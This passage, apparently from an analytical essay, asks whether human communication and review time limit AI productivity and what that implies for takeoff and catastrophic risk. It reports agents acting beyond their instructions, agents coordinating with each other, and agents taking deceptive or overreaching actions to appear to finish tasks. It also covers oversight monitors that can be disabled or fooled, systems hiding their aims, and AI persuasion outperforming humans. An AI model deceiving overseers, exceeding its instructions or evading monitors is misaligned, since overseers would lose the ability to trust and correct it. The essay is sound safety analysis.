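Reviews should also get shorter as models make fewer mistakes. In Lijo's model of checking, suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, and ten minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it but ten hours if she doesn't. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, she should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. At 1%, she should spend less than a minute, and below about 0.85% she shouldn't check at all. But to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, she would first have to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes.

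That model covers only mistakes that an independent checker could find, such as a wrong figure. A deck with no wrong figures could still propose something the director rejects when she sees it. She would have to read at least that part of the deck to find out.

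## Whether human time limits AI work in practice

The experts in GDPval assessed work that nobody was waiting for. At a firm, people who run short of time can approve a result after a glance, have a machine check it, or leave it in a queue. Their choices are easiest to see in software development, where programmers' tools record every proposed change and who approved it.

Suppose the finance director's firm gives everyone agents, and its output rises by far less than the agents' speed would suggest. One possible reason is slow communication. Another is that the agents make so many mistakes that people have to check everything, however well they explained what they wanted. Customers may not want more of what the firm makes, the firm may be short of computing power, or finished work may wait two weeks for a committee to meet. Giving the agents more context would help with slow communication,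 and a more accurate model would help with mistakes, but neither would increase demand, add computing power or make the committee meet sooner.

### Doubling output at a software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within 12 months by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

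The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. In their main estimate, AI use was associated with a 46% rise. Other methods gave average effects between 14% and 42%, and developers chose for themselves when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated effect also grew with use, from about 12% at first to a doubling after roughly nine months. Developers don't seem to have raised their counts by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

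The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by using AI reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

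Multiplying these figures suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer was therefore commenting on only slightly more pull requests than before, as we would expect if human attention were limited. Output still doubled because the company merged most of the extra changes without a written human comment.

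Changes that got a considered review still had to wait. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

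It isn't clear how much the missing reviews mattered. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one didn't rise, and developers were no more likely than expected to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. However, He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. If the reviews had been catching few problems, human attention limited output before 2025 mainly because the company required reviews. If they had been catching many, skipping them may cause the company trouble later.

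Scarce compute probably didn't cause the delays, since the company put no cap on its developers' use of AI, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Weak demand can't explain a queue for review either, although the number of pull requests doesn't show whether customers wanted the changes. Slow organisational change probably explains some of the ten months the company took to reach its target, because it was rebuilding its review process at the same time.

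Poor communication is harder to separate from unreliable work, because He and colleagues didn't sort reviewers' comments by reason. A reviewer might have pointed out that the code crashes, or that customers on an old contract need the feature too. The age of the code offers a hint. AI use went with 44% more pull requests in collections of code started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and that 12% could have been chance. Old code often depends on reasons that nobody wrote down, so the difference fits the view that missing context is the limit. But the newer code also used more modern technology, which the models may have handled better.

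Three new Claude models came out during the study, and He et al. tried to estimate the effect of each release to see how much greater ability helps. They then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it showed just as large an effect. Usage was climbing so steeply that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effects of more use or of people getting better at briefing their agents.

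The weak result for older code may help explain a 2025 METR trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools than without them. Those tools are now very out of date. However, METR's more recent estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview measures what a model can finish alone, so a developer might still lose time explaining a shorter task in code she knows well. The trial shows that people can spend more time directing and correcting a system than it saves them, but it doesn't show how often this happens now.

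### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. Because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately, the researchers matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

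The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. The table compares developers who adopt all three with developers who use none.

| Measure | Multiple after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
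| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

In other words, commits rise by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. Suppose that code and human effort matter equally at one stage and that we start with one unit of each. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

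output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and infinite code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort would double output.

These results fit a human bottleneck, but Demirer and colleagues inferred it from the shape of the decline, without measuring how long people spent on the work. Other things could produce a similar decline. AI-written code may be wordier, in which case some of the 17-fold rise in lines doesn't reflect more work. Developers may put more into each release, or a project may release monthly regardless of how much is ready. Even if human effort is the limit, the estimate doesn't separate the time people spend explaining what they want from time spent testing, deciding or fixing mistakes.

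Weak demand could matter too. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of these apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. A larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

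A developer could explain a new calorie counter perfectly to an AI agent and still have no users if nobody wants another one. But part of the problem may be that the developer didn't talk to enough people before choosing what to build. A developer who had spent a month talking to nurses might have built something they needed, and faster coding doesn't shorten those conversations.

### Inside the AI laboratories

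If any organisation can do without human time, it should be an AI laboratory. Much of the context an AI needs is in code and experiment logs, the staff know the tools well, and the company has a strong incentive to remove any step that slows research. All the figures that follow come from the laboratories, which sell the systems they describe.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a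 person would have needed. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

A count of interventions doesn't measure how much human time they took. Suppose a six-hour task needs half an hour of briefing and review. If someone also intervenes twice, for five minutes each time, leverage is nine. If each intervention takes an hour, leverage is 2.4. The post also doesn't say why people intervened. They might have been correcting a mistake, supplying a fact only they knew, changing their minds after seeing a result, or stepping in only because they happened to be watching.

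OpenAI also reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Colleagues say that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's research systems. This is some evidence that agents can replace human explanation when they can get the answer from code, logs or a quick test. But high-level planning makes up very little of the text that the agents produce, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

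Compute is also scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, security restrictions on Astra, then its newest model, cut the computing power going to Astra's class of models by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for it. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as others diminish, but its figures don't show whether an extra researcher or an extra thousand chips would currently speed up its work more.

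Anthropic publishes a different measure. Its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, though Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the measure on internal work records, including Slack messages, and found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously.

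The jump to 26% suggests that people now need to specify much less of the method in that part of the work. But the figure doesn't measure how long they spend supervising or how much faster the research moves.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic vary widely. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

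These figures can all be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, making coding eight times faster would less than double the overall speed if coding had originally taken less than 57% of the time and nothing else changed. The rest of the time might go to human discussion and review, or to experiments that take a week to run however quickly someone writes the code. Some of the extra output may also matter less than earlier work. Anthropic mentions exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done.

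The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside the company. In its own essay, Anthropic says only that review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. It therefore isn't a complete substitute for people, though the company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs.

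In one of Anthropic's examples, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. It needed hardly any human time because it could find the cause by running tests on the computers. The engineer didn't know the cause, so couldn't have told Claude what it was.

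### Research without a score

Agents have also done well on some research problems. Anthropic describes an experiment in which the aim was for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always find out whether an idea had worked. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

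Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks without a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked them to write a paper answering each question. Each run had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The two agent papers scored two and one on a scale from one to six.

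The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and spent the remaining days polishing weaker results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

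Ability and communication are the only explanations left here. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent, they didn't have to wait for a committee, and demand had no bearing on the scores. The original authors deliberately gave no hints about promising approaches, which is stricter than the way most people supervise. One of them, David Africa, saw a progress report and noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A supervisor who noticed this would have said so, and a single sentence might have sent the agent back to its first idea.

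However, AI reviewers did criticize the agents' work, and they raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked judgement, and this seems the best explanation for those problems, because the agents had the information and didn't use it well. It is less clear that the agents had been told which problems were fatal, since the AI reviewers buried the serious objections among minor ones. A human expert might have communicated something useful just by leaving the minor ones out.

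The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. They repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole model budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since. If their judgement is better, researchers will need to spend less time steering them, so the apparent communication limit in open-ended research today may partly be a limit on the models' ability.

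### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varied the model and the context separately while recording how long people spent on each task. A large firm could do this by taking tasks from its own backlog, so that somebody wanted each result, and assigning them at random to a weaker or a stronger model. Half of each model's tasks would come with only the usual brief. For the other half, researchers would first hold a long interview with the person responsible and her colleagues, then give the model everything relevant they could supply along with the brief. Nobody would know which model they were using, because people might check a famous model's work less carefully.

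Software would log the minutes people spent on briefing, answering questions, reviewing and correcting. Independent experts would judge the finished work, because a reviewer can always save time by accepting worse work. The table gives invented results for five simple possibilities, in human minutes per acceptable piece of work, excluding the interviews.

| What limits the work | Weaker model, usual brief | Weaker model, full context | Stronger model, usual brief | Stronger model, full context |
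|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context, which neither model can infer | 80 | 35 | 80 | 35 |
| Mistakes, even with full context | 80 | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Missing context, which the stronger model can infer | 80 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Missing context, which only the stronger model can use | 80 | 80 | 80 | 35 |
| Something else | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Real results would be mixed, and would probably differ between board decks and bug fixes. The 35 minutes that remain in several rows might go to decisions that people make only when they see the work, or to checks they would insist on however good it was. Researchers could learn more by asking reviewers to explain each correction, then checking whether the agent had the information it needed. If it did, the agent made a mistake; otherwise, somebody hadn't told the agent or hadn't decided yet.

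The firm would also have to count the time spent on interviews. A two-hour interview that saved 45 minutes per task would be worth doing only if the answers could be reused on at least three tasks. Some of the most useful answers might be very quick to give, so it would help to record how long each one took.

The same experiment could test the other explanations. The firm could double the computing budget for a random half of the tasks and approve some low-risk tasks in advance. It could also record how long each task waited for a person, a computer or a committee, and check a month later whether anybody had used the results.

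If the human time per task varied by about as much as its average of 80 minutes, the firm would need roughly 500 tasks to have a good chance of detecting that the stronger model saved 20 minutes. The firm would need about 2,000 tasks to detect that the stronger model saved 20 minutes more with full context than without it. The experiment should also run for most of a year, because the gains in He and colleagues' study were still growing after several months of use. Both models would probably be out of date by then, so the firm would have to replace them during the experiment and try to keep the gap in ability about the same.

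## What follows for catastrophic risk

If human time limits what AI systems get done at work, it is tempting to conclude that AGI would be fairly safe as well. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Useful work needs instructions, answers and review from people.
2. People supply these slowly.
3. An AGI's impact will therefore grow gradually, however intelligent it is.
4. Gradual change leaves time to notice problems and respond.

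People usually argue for only some of these steps. *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* supports the first step for office work. *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take off* gives the low bandwidth of reading and writing as a reason to expect a slower takeoff. But its example is that a written description captures little of a scene, which limits what a model can learn from text more than how fast people can instruct it.

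Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast slow diffusion, come closest to making the whole inference. *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises them as also expecting that control will stay mostly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work. But they say this doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent in its usual form. Many arguments about catastrophe are about that kind of system.

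### From slow input to gradual change

The first two steps hold for much of today's office work, with exceptions such as translating Bun, where the old code made most of the explaining unnecessary. The third step doesn't follow from them. *Why the Job Market Still Looks Intact* gives the example of a job with 20 tasks, where each new generation of models learns two more. No model can do the whole job until the tenth generation, so the job may look safe until models can do the last 5 to 10% of it.

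Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks that each take a person an hour and a machine no time, and each generation of AI automates two more of them. The first generation cuts the job from 20 hours to 18, making it about 1.1 times as fast. The ninth cuts it from four hours to two, which doubles the speed. The tenth automates the last two tasks, and output then depends on computing power. Most of the effect comes at the end, even though each generation automates the same number of tasks. This assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. If they consist of finding out what a client wants, people might remain necessary for much longer.

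The fourth step also has problems. A slow takeoff would have the advantage of letting people study weaker systems and see small failures before large ones. But a sudden danger with a clear threshold, like switching on a new kind of particle collider, gives people an obvious moment to stop and think. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the overall risk. The people who have to respond are also slow, and a legislature that needs three years to pass a law gains little from one year's warning.

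### Work that nobody directs

A more basic problem is that communication slows work that people direct and check. The finance director spends 80 minutes on her board deck because she wants a particular kind of deck. A system pursuing its own aim wouldn't need to ask what she wanted or wait for her approval. In *That Alien Message*, humanity takes over its makers' world without instructions from them.

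A system that somebody sets loose with one short instruction needs almost as little communication with people. The number of bits needed to specify a result depends on what fraction of the possible results would be acceptable. If the director would be satisfied with only one possible deck in a million, she has to supply about 20 bits, while someone who would accept one outcome in four has to supply only two. "Make as much money as you can" leaves almost every choice to the system, and a person who doesn't care how the system does it has little reason to review its work. The same is true of someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't care what kind. The system would still need a lot of information about the world to succeed, but only a small part of it would be about people's wishes.

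In July 2026, AI agents acted beyond their instructions and coordinated with one another, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. So agents can clearly do a lot that nobody asked for or spent time briefing them on, but there is much less evidence that they pursue large aims of their own.

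### Facts, resources and cooperation

The best reply is that even a system with its own aims would depend on people. Some facts, such as why a client cancelled, exist only in people's heads, and a system doesn't learn them by becoming hostile. People also own the money, computers and equipment, and many plans need somebody to sign a form or unlock a door.

This is true, but the system would have more freedom than the director's agent. The agent must produce a deck for this board, so it needs to know this board's preferences. A system with a broad aim can choose whichever plan depends least on facts it lacks. It may also begin with considerable resources, since an agent that works inside a company already has access to some of the company's computers and files for its ordinary work.

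On the other hand, a system that has to hide its aims can't ask questions freely. The director's agent can show her three drafts and learn from her reaction, but a system with hidden aims might reveal them with its first mistake. Secrecy could slow it down a great deal if people are watching closely, but hardly at all otherwise. It would also have to wait for any slow physical process its plan required.

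The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that a hostile system could achieve any goal within hours. But these delays have little to do with specification and review, so we can't use the time firms spend on those to estimate how long such a system would need.

### Persuasion at reading speed

How much cooperation a system could get depends partly on how well it persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an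 AI about something non-political.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Random members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by only 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

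In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over debaters who had had a further eight hours of coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. At 238 words a minute, a person can read 294 words in about 74 seconds, which is less time than a debater took to write 54. Slow human communication therefore didn't protect people in these conversations,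 because the AI was supplying most of the information. Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the first three experiments and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. If a stranger asks an engineer to remove a safeguard, the engineer has training, colleagues and good reason to be suspicious.

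Still, a system looking for help might need to persuade only a few people for an afternoon. A canvasser would need 233 hours to hold a thousand 14-minute conversations, while an AI system could hold them all at once. But it would first have to reach a thousand people willing to talk for that long, which Hackenburg and colleagues think could be difficult because many platforms require users to prove who they are.

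### Why firms will want to instruct and check less

If instruction and review take up most of the time a job requires, cutting them saves the most time. In the board deck example, an infinitely fast agent would save the director ten minutes of waiting, while skipping her review would save 45. A company whose competitors skip review will be tempted to do the same, even if all of them would prefer that everyone reviewed the work.

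Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that this pressure is strongest in AI research. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and use "handoff" to mean AI companies giving agents first the work, then the review, and eventually the decisions. They quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session that never had to wait would finish five times as fast, whereas an infinitely fast Claude that still had to wait would finish only 1.25 times as fast. These figures overstate what the company as a whole would gain, because people leave one session idle while they work on another. But they do show why a hurried manager would try to remove the waiting rather than speed up Claude.

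Automated monitors already do most of the work of reviewing agents' behaviour at Anthropic. They flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading all of them would need at least 200,000 people working full time, so the company can't simply go back to having people check everything. Its safety depends on how good the monitors are. METR found that monitoring systems at AI companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that some could be disabled or fooled.

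The remaining human review may also get worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use decades of automation research to argue that overseeing a machine erodes the skills needed to do it. People who approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. People who rarely do the work also become less able to spot a mistake or take over. The paper's proposed remedies include pausing deliberately at important points, rotating reviewers, and having them practise the underlying task. All of these take human time, so competition discourages them too.

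Less checking doesn't always mean less control. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps than beginners but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have learned where mistakes are likely, and interrupting at the right moment gives them more control than approving many steps without looking.

A firm also has good reason to check work when it would bear the cost of a mistake, but most of the cost of a catastrophe falls on other people. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 billion in damage. The review is worth $10,000 to society. But a firm worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so the review is worth at most $500 to the firm, which saves money by skipping it. Liability rules or mandatory review could change this, but only if someone can tell whether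 a firm has really done the review.

### How much of what people value gets through

People also have to convey their values to AI systems, partly by rating or comparing a model's answers, which are then used to train the model. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats this feedback as a two-stage channel. What a person really wants shapes her judgement of an answer, and she then expresses that judgement as a rating or comment. Information can be lost at either stage, so the feedback can carry no more than the narrower stage allows.

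Suppose there are *M* equally likely things she might want, only the right one will do, and her feedback carries at most *C* bits. In this simple case, Cao's result is that

chance of choosing wrongly ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1)/log<sub>2</sub> *M*.

With 1,024 possibilities, log<sub>2</sub> *M* is 10. If the feedback carries four bits, the system will be wrong at least half the time, however intelligent it is. With the same four bits and about a million possibilities, it will be wrong at least 75% of the time, and reducing the error rate to 10% would take at least 17 bits. Collecting more examples doesn't lower these minimum error rates. The general formula also allows for mistakes that are only partly bad.

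That last claim depends on three strong assumptions. The possibilities must be distinct enough that an action suited to one is bad for all the others. The context must give no hint of which one is right. And each piece of feedback must concern a new target, chosen independently of the earlier ones, so that past feedback provides no information about the present case. If the person's values stayed the same, ten pieces of feedback with four bits each could convey up to 40 bits about them. If the context had already narrowed the 1,024 possibilities to four, the limit would no longer apply.

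So the result doesn't rule out developers conveying a stable set of values over several years. It also doesn't show how close they are to any limit, since Cao leaves measuring the capacity to future work. Cao suggests that once feedback has conveyed all it can about people's wishes, further training will fit the raters' quirks, which could help explain why models flatter their users. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

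Models are also trained on much of what people have written about what they value, so nobody needs to tell them that people object to being killed. People may therefore need to convey little information to avoid the worst outcomes, even if conveying everything a society values would take an enormous amount. But a model can predict what people value without acting on it. Training has to make the model act on those values, and people have to judge whether the training worked while seeing only a tiny share of what the model does.

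A communication limit makes AI more dangerous when the system lacks information about what people value. If an agent lacks information about the board, it gives the director a poor deck, and correcting the deck slows the work down. But missing information about values doesn't necessarily slow a system down, so it could be just as capable while acting on the wrong values.

### What a takeoff would look like

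If people's time remained the limit everywhere, including in AI research, better models would still raise output by raising leverage. If leverage doubled every year while people spent the same number of hours directing AI systems, those hours would replace 32 times as much work after five years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but people would still direct and check the work, and they could see each year's results before the next year's. The reassuring inference works best in this kind of takeoff.

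The limit might instead disappear first in AI research, because much of the context is already in code and logs and agents can test many of their ideas themselves. An AI laboratory is also its own customer, so it doesn't have to learn a client's tastes, persuade a board or get a patient's consent before it runs the next experiment. Its instructions can be as short as "make the model score higher on these tests", although that may leave out most of what the laboratory wants.

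*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, estimates that software improvements drove about half of the AI progress of the preceding five years, and that AI able to do all the research might speed up those improvements tenfold. If the other half continued at its usual pace, AI overall would progress 5.5 times as fast. The software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output with AI. At the faster pace, AI would advance in those ten months as much as it normally does in over four and a half years, so by the time a firm had reorganised itself around one model, that model would be long out of date.

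The talk lists several things that might prevent this, but doesn't present any of them as decisive: new ideas could become harder to find, training a new model from scratch takes time, and some experiments need a lot of computing power. Human communication isn't on the list because the estimate assumes AI that can do all of the research. Current systems can't. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, gave up too early on their best ideas. Pistillo and colleagues find that people at the leading companies still make the most consequential decisions, although those companies expect AI to be able to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

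In this second kind of takeoff, the wider economy could look reassuringly slow until quite late. Firms would still be explaining their boards' preferences to the previous year's agents while laboratories developed systems that needed far less explanation or no longer depended on anyone's approval. Because there would be little warning in sales and employment figures, Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report to governments how much of their review and decision-making they have given to agents.
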